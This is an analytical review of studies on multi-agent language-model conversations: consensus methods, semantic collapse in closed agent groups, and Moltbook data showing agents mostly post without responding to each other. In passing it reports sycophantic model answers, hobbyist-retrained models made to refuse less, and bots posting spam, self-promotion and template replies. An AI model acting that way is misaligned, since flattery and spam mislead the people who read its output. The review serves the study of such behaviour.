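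Two measures cover exploration: the number of distinct claims in the group and the share of claims that are extensions. The other three cover retention: the share of the original report that agents still express, how well extensions survive from one stage to the next, and how many stages an extension lasts on average.

The experiment used 40 short news cases, two from each of 20 Reuters reports. Five agents with fixed personas, all running GPT-4o mini, held four separate discussions of each event, covering its causes, its consequences, people's reactions and possible responses. Each discussion had four stages and started afresh from the report. At the end, every agent wrote a private summary.

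Jiang and colleagues compared free discussion with four methods that people use in meetings. In the Nominal Group Technique, members write down ideas alone, then share them anonymously and discuss them. In Delphi, a moderator compiles anonymous answers, and members revise their own in private. Policy Delphi is similar, but the moderator sets out the competing positions and the reasons for them. In these three methods and in free discussion, the agents pool what they have written. In brainwriting, each agent receives one item, develops it and passes it on. The researchers ran each of the four methods in a bare version and a full version that added instructions, for example to protect minority views or supply counterarguments.

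| Method | Unity | Distinct claims | Share of extensions | Report retained | Survival to next stage | Stages survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free discussion | 0.371 | 13.46 | 0.892 | 0.713 | 0.680 | 1.52 |
| Nominal Group, bare | 0.518 | 10.41 | 0.889 | 0.766 | 0.721 | 1.62 |
| Nominal Group, full | 0.323 | 13.24 | 0.943 | 0.513 | 0.643 | 1.39 |
| Delphi, bare | 0.497 | 10.88 | 0.887 | 0.750 | 0.703 | 1.54 |
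| Delphi, full | 0.275 | 14.92 | 0.920 | 0.630 | 0.635 | 1.42 |
| Policy Delphi, bare | 0.486 | 10.62 | 0.933 | 0.682 | 0.708 | 1.51 |
| Policy Delphi, full | 0.244 | 16.53 | 0.943 | 0.546 | 0.620 | 1.44 |
| Brainwriting, bare | 0.302 | 14.31 | 0.888 | 0.746 | 0.753 | 1.98 |
| Brainwriting, full | 0.172 | 18.18 | 0.902 | 0.693 | 0.668 | 1.66 |

Pooling made the agents more alike. In the bare versions, the pooled and relay groups began with almost the same unity (0.361 and 0.362), when each agent had written alone. By the fourth stage, unity had risen to 0.626 in the pooled groups and fallen to 0.286 in the relay. Over the same stages, the number of distinct claims fell from about 12.6 to 8.2 in the pooled groups and rose from 12.4 to 14.0 in the relay. The bare Nominal Group Technique forbids new claims after the first stage, which explains some of the pooled groups' drop. But bare Delphi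 has no such rule and still fell from 12.3 claims to 8.6, and free discussion fell from 15.6 to 10.8.

The extra instructions had a large effect in the opposite direction. Removing them reduced the number of distinct claims by 26.5% on average, with a drop in all 40 cases for every method, and raised unity by 61% to 99%. The same model can therefore produce a wide or a narrow discussion, depending on the instructions in its prompt and what it is given to read.

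Unity and the number of distinct claims moved in opposite directions (an average correlation of −0.82), which Jiang and colleagues treat as a trade-off between agreement and exploration. Part of this correlation results from how the measures are calculated, because both use the same match scores. When two agents' claims match, unity rises and the two count as one distinct claim.

The survival measures are weaker evidence of uptake than their names suggest. Except in Brainwriting, Jiang and colleagues look for a surviving extension in the later text of the same agent, so the survival rate misses a claim that one agent drops and another adopts at the next stage. Brainwriting follows claims from agent to agent along the relay, so its longer survival is not directly comparable with the rest. The two survival measures also differ from each other. In free discussion the survival rate is 0.68, yet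 79% of extensions last only one stage. The rate gives partial credit for partial matches, but the length measure does not. The length measure also counts a claim only once when several agents repeat it, and gives a length of one to anything that first appears in the final summary.

Jiang and colleagues checked only unity against human data, and they did so in three ways. In the largest check, with 33 items, people had rated the same fixed statements, so it didn't test how well the method matches claims. For another, the researchers picked 16 cases of either strong agreement or strong division, which made a high correlation (0.99) easy to get. Only the third check, which used free text, tested the whole method. Unity correlated at 0.64 with a human count of shared content, but with only ten topics, the true correlation could be anywhere from about zero to 0.9. Asking a newer model, Gemini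 3.8 Flash, for an overall score did almost as well (0.62) as computing unity with the same model (0.68).

The method does not test whether claims are true. About nine in ten claims went beyond the news report, and the method counts a sound inference the same as an invented fact. The results come from one small model, and the 40 cases are not fully independent, because each Reuters report supplied two of them. The finding about pooling is still fairly convincing, because it appears in several methods and the starting points were very close.

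### Spread by selection or by chance

Suppose 100 agents each post a different phrase, and every day after that, each agent repeats the phrase from a random post of the day before. No agent invents anything and no phrase has an advantage, but eventually every post will contain the same phrase. Each original phrase has a 1% chance of becoming that phrase. This process is called drift, and because of it, the success of one phrase is not evidence that agents prefer it.

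Researchers in artificial life, who build simulated evolving systems, faced the same problem in the 1990s. In *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998) gave each component of a system, such as a genotype, a counter that increased by one for every time step in which the component existed. They summarised the counters with three statistics: the number of components present, the average count per component, and new activity, which comes from components whose counts have just become high enough to suggest an advantage.

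To find that level, they ran a neutral shadow alongside the simulation. The shadow copies the mutation rate and the timing of every birth and death, but chooses at random which individual reproduces. Components that last much longer in the simulation than in its shadow probably do so because of selection. *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics* describes a simulated ecology in which only activity above 50 was likely to reflect adaptation. Earlier studies had used an arbitrary threshold of 10 individuals, but the distributions for the simulation and its shadow were almost the same between 10 and 50.

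Bedau and colleagues classified systems by whether their adaptive activity was absent, bounded or unbounded. The fossil record showed unbounded activity, but the simulation they tested, John Holland's Echo, did not. In *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution*, Maley built toy models that also showed unbounded activity, but the models were so unimpressive that Maley concluded open-ended evolution must involve more than the statistics measure.

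The method could be applied to Moltbook by treating claims or phrases as components. Agents in the shadow would post as often as the real ones and introduce new phrases at the same rate, but would choose at random which recent phrases to repeat. A phrase that spread further than any in the shadow would have had some advantage, though that advantage might come from the site's ranking of posts or from the models' training.

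A variant omits the shadow and sums the squares of all increases in a component's share of the population. *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025) applies it to simulated creatures. A phrase that jumps from 1% to 21% of posts between two measurements adds 0.04 to the total, but only 0.002 if it rises in equal steps over twenty measurement intervals. Squaring suppresses the small fluctuations typical of drift, but it also makes the result depend on how often the researcher measures and gives sudden fads more weight than ideas that spread slowly.

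Language makes it harder to decide what to count as a component. *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (2019) notes that researchers can collect statistics only on kinds of things they have specified in advance, so a count of phrases would miss a new format for posts. Components can also acquire new functions, which activity statistics ignore, according to *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025). For example, "Ship of Theseus" would count as the same phrase even after agents had turned it into a working model of their memory files. *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* (2022) adds that a rise in activity looks the same whether agents are improving on earlier work or just rearranging it. Activity statistics therefore cannot establish that agents build on one another's work, even when they rule out drift.

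### Novel and learnable

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness from the point of view of an observer who tries to predict what a system will produce next. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting item T after seeing the first t items. The output is novel if, for every t and every later T, there is a still later T′ with

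ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T)

so an observer who stops learning will always meet something harder to predict. It is learnable if, whenever t < t′ < T,

ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T)

which means that a longer history always helps.

The novelty and learnability conditions exclude different kinds of noise. A screen of random static, which resembles the output of agents at a very high temperature, is not novel, because an observer who has learned that all patterns are equally likely will never find a later frame harder to predict. A screen that keeps switching between unrelated channels stays surprising but isn't learnable, because earlier channels don't help predict the next. The same is true of agents that post on unrelated subjects. A series of posts that explains the Android Debug Bridge, then Tailscale, then how to combine them could meet both conditions for a while, because each post surprises a reader who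 missed the earlier ones and makes more sense to one who read them.

A finite transcript cannot show that something "always" holds, and the second condition, taken literally, would fail after a single spam post that taught the observer nothing. Researchers therefore have to look for trends over a limited period. Hughes and colleagues allow for this, citing AdA, an agent that learned more and more tasks in a simulated world until its novelty levelled off after about a month of training. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) likewise places language models with added memory on a continuum between static models and fully open-ended agents.

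Whether output counts as new and learnable also depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. A mouse could not learn from its designs, and a sufficiently advanced alien would not find them new. What counts as interesting depends on which prediction errors the observer cares about. A stream of ever stranger slogans in a recognisable style could count as new and learnable to an observer who tries to predict only the wording of posts, but an observer who tries to predict whether the commands in a post would run would learn nothing from it.

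### Good ideas and catchy slogans

Suppose one agent posts a fix that stops memory files from being overwritten, and another posts the line "we are the river, not the water". Each spreads to 5% of posts within a week and stays there. The fix and the line could have identical resonance, survival and activity, and both could beat a neutral model, even though the fix spread because it worked and the line may have spread because the agents' models readily produce sentences like it.

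The fix may even score lower than the line, because an agent that has installed the fix has no further reason to mention it, while the line fits under any post. The French deputies similarly stopped discussing a report once they had passed it. Checking whether later agents modify what they copy doesn't reliably tell the two apart either, because agents should copy a working command exactly.

A researcher could distinguish a fix for lost notes from a slogan by measuring something other than text. The researcher could give the fix to a random half of the agents and the slogan to the other half, then count how many agents in each half lose their notes over the next month.

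## The view that closed groups of agents narrow in meaning

The idea that a machine can only rearrange what people put into it is older than the computer. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a programmable calculating machine that Charles Babbage had designed but never built. She wrote that it "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything". She was warning against exaggerated hopes, and added that preparing mathematics for the engine would probably throw new light on the mathematics.

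The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) turned her objection into a question about amplification. A person can inject an idea into a machine, which responds and then falls quiet, "like a piano string struck by a hammer". Turing also compared the machine to a pile of nuclear fuel. A neutron entering a small pile causes a disturbance that dies away, but in a large enough pile the disturbance keeps growing. Turing thought that most human minds are "subcritical", because an idea presented to them produces less than one idea in reply on average. A few are "supercritical" and build a whole theory from it. If each idea prompts 0.8 others on average, one injected idea leads to 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 5 ideas in total. If each prompts 1.1, the expected total has no limit. Turing asked whether a machine could be supercritical and left the question open.

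Kong and colleagues argue that a conversation in a closed group of language models moves a short distance from its opening in meaning and stays there, even though the agents keep using new words. They call this semantic collapse. In a closed group, all new material comes from the models themselves, and a model tends to continue a text in ways that resemble what the text already contains. Each message then becomes part of what the next agent reads.

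### Three agents and no topic

The main experiment put three copies of one model into a conversation with no assigned topic. Each agent's prompt gave it a name and included the line "You exist in an infinite space with no constraints or rules." Each agent could take any action, alone or with the others. In each round the agents wrote in random order. A separate model decided whether a message addressed the other agents. If it did, each of them wrote a reaction. The agents saw recent messages and a selection of older ones from a database, but nothing from outside the conversation.

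The researchers deliberately set no topic, because a topic would itself keep a conversation from drifting. They did three runs of 1,000 rounds with each of five models, 15 runs in total. The models were Claude Sonnet 5, Phi-4, GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4-mini.

By the second half of these runs, the conversations had stopped moving away from the opening. Their average distance from it was only 0.192, and that distance rose by about 0.001 per 100 rounds, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

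Two other measures fell. The normalized Vendi Score dropped from 0.716 in the first third of a run to 0.696 in the last third. Each sample contained ten snippets, so the effective number of different snippets went from about 7.2 to 7.0. The topic model, which uses only word counts, showed a larger change. The effective number of topics in a ten-round block fell from 2.38 in the first 100 rounds to 1.65 in the last 100, and the leading topic's share rose from 71% to 84%. The effective number of topics declined in all 60 versions of the analysis, which varied the number of topics in the model and the random starting point.

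Meanwhile, the agents were still introducing about 0.7 previously unused words per 100 in the last 200 rounds, so the conversations would have seemed productive to anyone who measured only vocabulary growth.

The human discussions, six matched Reddit threads, were much more varied than the models' text. They lay 0.140 further from their starting point and had a Vendi Score of 0.562, against 0.249 for the models. With 20 passages per sample, those scores correspond to roughly 11 and 5 effectively different passages. Adjusting for the larger number of people in the threads reduced the difference in Vendi Score from 0.313 to 0.225.

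### Thirteen attempted remedies

Kong and colleagues then tried 13 kinds of changes to the setup, usually with three runs of 200 rounds per model. The table gives the change in cosine distance relative to the standard setup, with the lowest and highest results where they tested several models or versions.

| Change to the setup | Models | Distance from start | Distance between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
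| Temperature of 0, 0.5, 1.2 or 2 instead of 0.9 | 4 | −0.145 to +0.062 | −0.340 to +0.095 |
| Messages of up to 1,500 tokens instead of 200 | 4 | −0.048 to +0.058 | −0.195 to −0.025 |
| No long-term memory | 1 | lower | −0.178 |
| More varied selection of memories | 4 | −0.071 to +0.033 | −0.193 to −0.034 |
| Other prompts and personas | 4 | −0.112 to +0.089 | −0.215 to +0.027 |
| Three different models together | 3 | −0.011 | −0.086 |
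| Models with fewer refusals | 2 | −0.038 to +0.012 | −0.106 to +0.098 |
| Less sycophancy | 1 | +0.022 | +0.010 |
| Penalty for resembling recent messages | 1 | −0.034 | −0.106 |
| Reinforcement learning for diversity | 1 | +0.403 | +0.259 |
| 1, 5 or 10 agents instead of 3 | 4 | −0.075 to +0.084 | −0.278 to +0.218 |
| Other simulation software | 5 | −0.128 to +0.200 | −0.259 to +0.049 |
| Unrelated text inserted every 30 rounds | 1 | +0.052 | −0.017 |

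Only reinforcement learning produced a significant increase on either measure after correction for multiple comparisons. That increase was worthless, because the model, Qwen-7B, made one early jump and then wrote different nonsense in each run. One run kept repeating variants of "next step" in English and Chinese, while another mixed fragments of code with talk of "mathematical" ways of doing things.

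Temperature had the largest effect on vocabulary. Between temperatures 0 and 2, Phi-4's vocabulary grew about 36-fold, while its conversations' distance from the start fell from 0.15 to 0.02. GPT-4-mini's vocabulary grew 21-fold, and the distance fell from 0.11 to 0.03. But the text at temperature 2 was gibberish, so the result shows only that adding random words does not add meaning. It isn't evidence that randomness in general makes conversations narrower, and the researchers don't claim it is.

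One of the other changes made agents less agreeable, to test whether they converge because they agree too readily. The researchers compared Llama 3 8B's internal activity for answers that matched a user's stated views with its activity for answers that did not. Subtracting the difference while the model wrote cut its preference for matching answers by 58%. The treated model even answered "No" when asked whether it agreed that 2 + 2 = 4, although it went on to call the sum a fact. Its conversations still stayed as close to their starting points as before.

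Safety training could also cause the narrowing, since it teaches models to avoid many kinds of text. But two models that hobbyists had retrained to refuse less showed no significant improvement. Combining GPT-4-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Phi-4 in one conversation didn't help either.

Many of the changes made separate runs more alike, which may be partly because some runs were given a shared subject. One alternative prompt told the agents to brainstorm about AI research, with one agent proposing ideas, one criticising them and one keeping minority ideas alive. The standard runs had no common subject, so a smaller distance between the brainstorming runs doesn't mean that they were less imaginative.

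### How a conversation could trap itself

In another test, a single agent wrote alone, reading only its own earlier messages. Its distance from the start also rose early and then levelled off, and it didn't differ significantly from the groups' distance for any of the four models. So the levelling off doesn't require exchange between agents, and Kong and colleagues look for its cause in how a model responds to its own past output.

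The proposed explanation is a feedback loop. A model's next words depend on the text in its context. Phrases that were common early in a conversation appear there often, so the model is more likely to write them again, and each repetition adds another copy to the context. Rare phrases get less reinforcement and eventually drop out. The process then repeats with a narrower set of phrases.

As evidence, the researchers identified the most common and the rarest words in the first 40 rounds and checked which remained in use at the end of 200 rounds. By then, 92% of the most common words were still in use, but only 17% of the rarest were. This gap is less informative than it looks, because chance alone would produce a low survival rate for rare words. If a word occurs once in the first four ten-round blocks and its underlying frequency never changes, its chance of appearing in the last block is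 1 − e^(−1/4), or about 22%. The vocabulary was also growing, so new words were appearing while the rare ones disappeared. A shuffled transcript would be a suitable baseline.

The second piece of evidence comes from a language model's attention heads, the components that determine how much each earlier word contributes to predicting the next one. Some of them, called induction heads, continue patterns. If "river" has usually been followed by "of light" in a conversation, then when "river" appears again, an induction head uses those earlier occurrences to make "of" more likely.

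The researchers fed transcripts to Llama 3 8B and recorded the activity of its attention heads. In 759 cases, a word had appeared earlier with several different continuations. The most common continuation had an average advantage of 3.92 on the model's internal scale, a difference that makes one word about 50 times as likely as another, and it was the model's top prediction in 61% of cases. The advantage tended to be larger when the induction heads gave more attention to the earlier examples (correlation 0.62). The attention that the four strongest heads gave to these examples increased slightly as the conversation went on (p = 0.038).

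These results show that the copying mechanism operates in these transcripts, but not that it causes the narrowing, and the researchers describe the loop only as a candidate mechanism. Induction heads respond to repetition in any text, including text written by people. Running long Reddit threads through the same model would show whether the increase is specific to conversations between models. A direct test would be to switch off the induction heads during a conversation and check whether it ranged more widely.

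A compression test better supports part of the idea. Late text was easier to compress when the compression program had already seen earlier text from the same run than when it had seen text from other runs of the same model, and this advantage grew with time. Agents therefore seem to depend increasingly on the phrasing of their own conversation, although the effect was small.

The feedback loop doesn't make all models write alike. A classifier trained on shorter conversations was 97% accurate at identifying which of the five models had written a round of text, and it was slightly more accurate late in the runs than early on. The four models the researchers compared all shifted from statements toward questions, but some became warmer in tone while another became more detached.

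### Narrowing without training

Semantic collapse differs from model collapse, in which a model loses variety because its training data include text written by models. Rare kinds of text are underrepresented in the new data, so the next model produces fewer of them, and the loss grows with each generation. Model collapse changes the model itself, whereas in these conversations only the context changed, and the models stayed the same apart from the one with reinforcement learning. An agent that starts a new conversation with an empty memory therefore gets its original range back, while a collapsed model needs better training data.

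Kong and colleagues suggest that the two could be linked. If developers train models on long conversations between agents, the data may have lost variety before training begins. The link is plausible, but they did not test it by training a model on their transcripts.

Other closed loops have broken down into repetition. Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact*, had Mistral Nemo and Llama 2 13B respond to each other for 25 turns in 50 conversations, each starting from a different sentence. In 35 of them, the models got stuck in a loop. One that began with train stations at night ended with "I like to go to the local grocery store", then the pharmacy, the post office, the library and so on. These were base models, which have learned to continue text but have not been trained as assistants, so safety training didn't cause the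 loops. But each message was at most 50 tokens long, and each model read only the other's latest message, so a loop could form easily.

*The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026) describes a similar case, in which an agent called VulnHunter-Bot ignored what it was replying to and repeated a template containing the phrase "Keep building". A single case doesn't show how often this happens. Repeating a template also differs from the problem in the 1,000-round runs, where the wording kept changing.

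### Narrow from the start or getting narrower?

A conversation's distance from its opening can level off even if it keeps moving among a fixed range of subjects, so the plateau alone doesn't show that the range is shrinking.

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, found a pattern of this sort in shorter exchanges. They measured how far models' word predictions departed from those of GPT-4.1 while the models followed conflicting instructions or played customers. The departure didn't keep growing but fluctuated around a stable level, and reminders of the original goal lowered that level, from 20.4 to 17.6 in Llama 3.1 8B. To find the level, they fitted the equation

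change in the next turn = a + b × current departure

When b is negative, large departures tend to shrink, and the equilibrium level is −a/b. Purely random fluctuation also gives a negative b, so the equation alone does not prove that anything pulls the model back. The study also measured departure from a reference model, not variety. Still, it shows that levelling off can mean equilibrium rather than decay.

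Kong and colleagues reply that their claim doesn't depend on the plateau alone, because the Vendi Score and the number of topics also fell. These are the right measures, but the fall in the Vendi Score is tiny, with a confidence interval from 0.003 to 0.038. The fall in topics is larger, but the method may exaggerate it. They fitted 20 topics to 15 runs, and most of the text came from after the conversations had settled. The topic model could therefore give each run a topic that closely matches its settled style, which would make early text look like a mixture of topics even if it were no broader than late text. Fitting the topics to equal amounts of early and late text would test this.

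The Reddit comparison is more informative about when the difference arises. Between the early and late parts of the matched texts, the Vendi Score fell by 0.015 for the models and rose by 0.025 for people, so the gap between them widened by 0.040. The average gap was 0.313. If the change was gradual, the gap was already about 0.29 in the first third of the text. The models' conversations were therefore narrow from the beginning and became only slightly narrower, so the evidence that they are narrow is much better than the evidence that they collapse.

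The unusual prompt may also contribute to the narrowness. Phi-4's settled conversations fell into two groups. The most characteristic words of one included "information", "clarity" and "guidance", and those of the other included "feedback", "engagement" and "strategies". An assistant might write this way when waiting for a task. Three people given the same instructions and nothing else to discuss might not do much better. The researchers answer that distances also levelled off under other prompts, and that the models stayed closer to their starting point than people did when both had the same Reddit question. This is a good reply to the concern about the empty prompt. But the Reddit questions still gave the agents no way to find anything out, such as a search tool or a program to run, so the result applies to closed loops and not to agents in general.

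### Too few runs to rule out a remedy

With three runs per condition, a remedy would need a very large effect to count as significant. One alternative prompt told the agents to treat their memories as a list of things to avoid and to choose a new direction each time. It raised GPT-4-mini's distance from the start by 0.089, about three quarters of the baseline of about 0.12, but the increase was not significant after correction. Given the reported standard error, the distance would have had to roughly double for the increase to be significant. Under AutoGen, a framework for running groups of agents, Phi-4's distance more than doubled, rising by 0.200, but this increase was not significant either (p = 0.062).

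Kong and colleagues tested each model separately, but averaging over the models gives a different impression. The avoid-repetition prompt raised the distance in all four models, by 0.054 on average. Combining the reported standard errors gives about 0.019 for that average, so the increase is nearly three times its standard error. The average increase for AutoGen is 0.085, with a standard error of about 0.027. However, these calculations pick out two promising results after the fact, and standard errors from so few runs tend to be too small. The increases could also come from a single early jump, as in the reinforcement learning test, and neither change increased the average distance between runs. The two tests are worth repeating with perhaps 20 runs each, but these results don't prove that either remedy works.

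The researchers say that no remedy "reliably" restored diversity, but that they tried only one or a few of the many possible versions of each kind. They found no sign that more capable models narrowed less, but do not rule out that future models will. They also say that their experiments do not test whether groups of models can produce new knowledge.

### Analogies from information theory

Two mathematical results seem to explain why closed loops must narrow, but the first, the data processing inequality, shows only that they can't regain lost information about how they began. Processing a signal can't add information about its source, and each round of conversation processes the text of earlier rounds. A conversation can lose information about its opening without narrowing. If it jumped to a random subject in every round, it would lose that information at once and remain extremely varied.

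The second result comes from algorithmic information theory. The shortest complete description of a program's output can't be much longer than the program and its input, since those already describe the output. This result applies to programs that make no random choices, whereas language models usually pick each word partly by chance. It looks like a modern version of Lovelace's objection, and Turing's reply to her applies here too. Even without chance, producing the output from a short description can take an enormous amount of work. All the theorems of a branch of mathematics may follow from a page of axioms, but proving one of them can still be a discovery. Turing thought it a fallacy to assume that a mind sees all the consequences of a fact as soon as it learns the fact, because this assumption leaves no value in "the mere working out of consequences".

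Kong and colleagues present both results only as analogies and say that neither proves that collapse is inevitable. Experiments are needed to show whether these groups are subcritical. In the test that comes closest to doing so, the researchers added passages on unrelated subjects to the prompts of GPT-4-mini agents every 30 rounds. The conversations briefly moved away and then returned, with an average distance from the start of 0.203.

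The injected ideas faded like the sound of a struck piano string, but the test made it hard for an idea to survive. The added passages did not go into the agents' memory, so an idea could persist only if an agent wrote about it immediately, and the agents had no reason to care about a random passage. Turing also expected most people to let an injected idea die. The test can't show that agents are less likely than people to build on an injected idea without human groups that receive the same interruptions.

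## The view that agents post side by side without exchanging anything

An agent can build on another agent's idea only if it reads the idea and responds to it. Several research teams looked for this on Moltbook and found very little. Shekkizhar and Earle call what they saw "interaction theater", meaning that thousands of agents write fluent text in the same place, mostly without responding to each other, and a visitor mistakes it for discussion.

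### Comments that would fit under any post

Shekkizhar and Earle merged three public collections of Moltbook data for the three weeks up to 17 February 2026. The merged data contain 800,730 posts and 3,530,443 comments by 22,651 agents. By the compression test, which is weak for short comments, 67.5% of agents vary what they write. But the comments have little to do with the posts. In a sample of about 50,000 comments, 65% shared no more vocabulary with the post they appeared under than with random posts.

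One post, "Roadmaps as mood boards", argued that a plan must name its constraint. An agent replied by contemplating "the nature of digital existence". Another agent commented "Great insight! Everyone follow and upvote!" under an announcement of an identity service for agents.

Counting shared words overstates how many comments are generic, because it misses paraphrases. In the sample, 56% of comments shared no content word with their post, but 29% of those were still related to the post in meaning, judged by embeddings. Therefore, between 40% and 50% of comments are generic by both measures, not 65%.

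Comments also repeat words from earlier comments. Across 20,000 posts with at least five comments, the share of words new to the comment thread was 82% in the second comment, 32% in the fifteenth and 10% in the thirtieth. But common words recur in any thread, and 54% of the word pairs in the fifteenth comment were new, so these figures don't support Shekkizhar and Earle's conclusion that two-thirds of the content has already been said by the fifteenth comment. The thirtieth comment is also unrepresentative of ordinary threads, because the median post gets four comments and only about one in twenty gets more than 24. Some very long threads are the work of a single agent, such as one that commented 1,002 times on the same post.

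Claude Sonnet 4.5 also sorted the 2,000 comments it had rated for responsiveness into six categories. It labelled 28% as spam, 22% as off topic, 17% as self-promotion, 13% as substantive, 12% as on topic but thin, and 8% as generic praise. The researchers drew a quarter of the sample from highly specific comments and the rest from comments with zero or negative specificity, so these percentages don't describe the whole platform. About 43% of the highly specific comments were substantive, compared with about 3% of the rest. Roughly 35% of all comments on Moltbook have some specificity. Even if 43% of those and 3% of the others were substantive, only about 17% of the platform's comments would be substantive.

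A second model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated 200 of the same comments and chose the same category for 66.5% of them. Chance would produce about 24% agreement. Cohen's kappa was 0.557, usually considered moderate, on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Both judges are Anthropic models and may make the same mistakes, so human ratings of even a few hundred comments would be a useful check.

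### Threads that nobody returns to

Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments over 40 days, up to 9 March. In 91.4% of the threads with any comments, the author of the post wrote none of them, which the paper reports as 91.4% of authors never returning to their threads. In 85.6% of these threads, no comment received a reply. Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, found the same pattern at the start, with 93.5% of comments in Moltbook's first three and a half days getting no reply. Real threads may be somewhat deeper than these figures suggest, because Moltbook's data service made deeply nested comments hard to collect.

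Reciprocity measures whether agents answer each other. In a network with an arrow from each agent to every agent it has replied to, reciprocity is the share of arrows that have another arrow pointing back. Zerhoudi and colleagues counted 1,151,825 arrows and 18,855 pairs of agents that had replied to each other. Those pairs account for 37,710 arrows, so reciprocity was 3.3%.

They compare this with 22% on Twitter, but the Twitter figure is for follows, which take one click to return. Reciprocity also depends on platform size. Holtz found 19.7% when Moltbook had about 6,000 active agents. As tens of thousands more joined, any two agents became less likely to see each other's posts.

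A fairer baseline accounts for how active each agent is. In *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*, Hou and Ji (2026) randomly rewired the reply network of 17,417 agents as it stood on 2 February. Each agent still replied to, and received replies from, the same number of agents, but its partners changed. Pairs of agents replied to each other less often in the real network than in the rewired ones. This is the best structural evidence for the side-by-side view, although it covers only the first week. Hou and Ji add that the platform's design, or the way people configured the agents, may be the cause.

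Voting is even rarer than replying. On Reddit, votes help readers find good comments, but on Moltbook 97.3% of comments have no upvotes, and only 1,084 of the 6.7 million have a downvote. Posts do get upvotes, but the top 10% of posts received 96.64% of them, according to an analysis cited in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Jiang et al., 2026). Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that votes don't reflect quality, because upvotes hardly correlate with a post's length (0.063) or with whether it contains a link (0.018). Their conclusion may be right, but length and links are poor measures of quality. Even votes that reflected quality might not help much, since Li and colleagues found that agents barely respond to feedback.

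Zerhoudi and colleagues also used a classifier to label how each comment relates, as an argument, to what it answers. It found no argumentative relation in 64.6% of cases, support in 34.2%, rephrasing in 1.3% and conflict in 0.01%. A comment without an argumentative relation can still be relevant, for example if it asks a question or thanks the author. The classifier was also trained on human debates, so it probably misses disagreement between agents. One of the comments that Shekkizhar and Earle's judge rated highest was an objection to a boast about a payment network's speed. The agent replied that if the speed depends on a few operators, "it's just centralized infra with extra steps". The classifier's results are reasonable evidence that agents rarely argue, but not that two-thirds of comments ignore the post.

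### Token minting and a few very busy accounts

Averages for the whole platform are misleading because much of the text isn't an attempt at conversation. Ayan (2026), in *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform*, analysed 2.19 million posts and found that 62.8% were cryptocurrency operations. Most of these were a single line of code claiming units of a token. A program outside Moltbook reads the line and credits the units to the agent. Such posts contain nothing to discuss, and only 8.2% of them received a comment, compared with 61.3% of posts in ordinary language. The 59.6% of posts that Zerhoudi and colleagues report as getting no comments are therefore largely token claims.

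The comments are just as unevenly distributed. Ayan found that 0.16% of posts attracted 52.8% of all comments, mostly short, formulaic replies from a handful of bots. In Zerhoudi and colleagues' data, the three busiest accounts wrote about 2.2 million of the 8 million posts and comments, or 27%. Holtz found that 34.1% of messages in the first days were exact duplicates, and that seven texts made up 16.1% of all messages. Two of the seven advertised the same Trump-themed coin. Spam scripts like these are poor evidence of how a capable agent responds to another agent's idea.

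Even with the minting posts removed, agents have little back-and-forth. Reciprocity among agents that write in ordinary language is still only 2.69%. Across the platform, 93.4% of comments answer a post directly rather than another comment, even though more than four-fifths of all comments are on ordinary-language posts. These figures don't support Ayan's suggestion that minting posts largely explain the shallow threads and low reciprocity found in earlier studies.

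### Signs that agents do read each other

Ayan also tested whether comments are on topic by comparing the embeddings of 50,000 posts and their comments with those of random pairs. The average cosine similarity was 0.182 for real pairs and 0.117 for random ones. Ayan describes the comments as on-topic, "drive-by" reactions and infers that the agents must be reading the posts.

The gap is small and may not come from agents reading each other's posts. The random pairs came from the whole platform, so an agent that writes only about trading, and only in trading communities, would beat that baseline without reading any posts. Comparing each comment with other posts from the same community would be a stricter test.

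Replies to comments are better evidence. Shekkizhar and Earle found that they make up only 5% of all comments, but their average word overlap with the comment they answer is 0.095, compared with 0.024 between a post and the comments that answer it directly. Part of this fourfold difference arises because the score falls as the text being answered gets longer, and posts tend to be longer than comments. For example, a reply with eight content words that shares two of them with an eight-word comment scores 2/14, or 0.14. If it shared two with a sixty-word post, it would score 2/66, or 0.03.

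Shekkizhar and Earle also found that only 27% of replies to comments shared no words with the text they answered, compared with 56% of direct comments on posts. Length alone should have produced the opposite difference, because a shorter text offers fewer words to match. They warn that the agents that use the reply function may simply be more sophisticated. Even so, some agents on Moltbook clearly respond to what others write. The claim that agents exchange nothing is therefore too strong, although sustained exchange is rare.

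### What the instruction files told agents to do

Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute the lack of conversation on Moltbook to the checklist that its agents follow at each visit. Until about 1 March, the checklist had no step for checking replies to an agent's own posts. Agents also largely ignored advice in the instruction files to upvote helpful posts and welcome newcomers. The researchers compared agents' behaviour in the seven days before and after each of six edits to these files (four days after the last edit). They conclude that agents perform explicit steps and obey hard limits, but that soft guidance has no effect.

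| Date | Edit | Reported change |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Limit of 100 comments a day | None visible |
| 5 February | Visits every 30 minutes instead of every four hours | Posts with any comment fell from 90.1% to 32.0% |
| 8 February | Limits on an agent's first 24 hours | New agents' first-day actions fell by 88% |
| 14 February | Ban on promoting cryptocurrency in m/general | Cryptocurrency posts there fell by 83% |
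| 25 February | Maths puzzles before a post appears, looser advice on following | Posts rose by 160%, and the spam rate from 8.3% to 15.6% |
| About 1 March | New checklist with replies to one's own posts as top priority | Posts fell by 48% |

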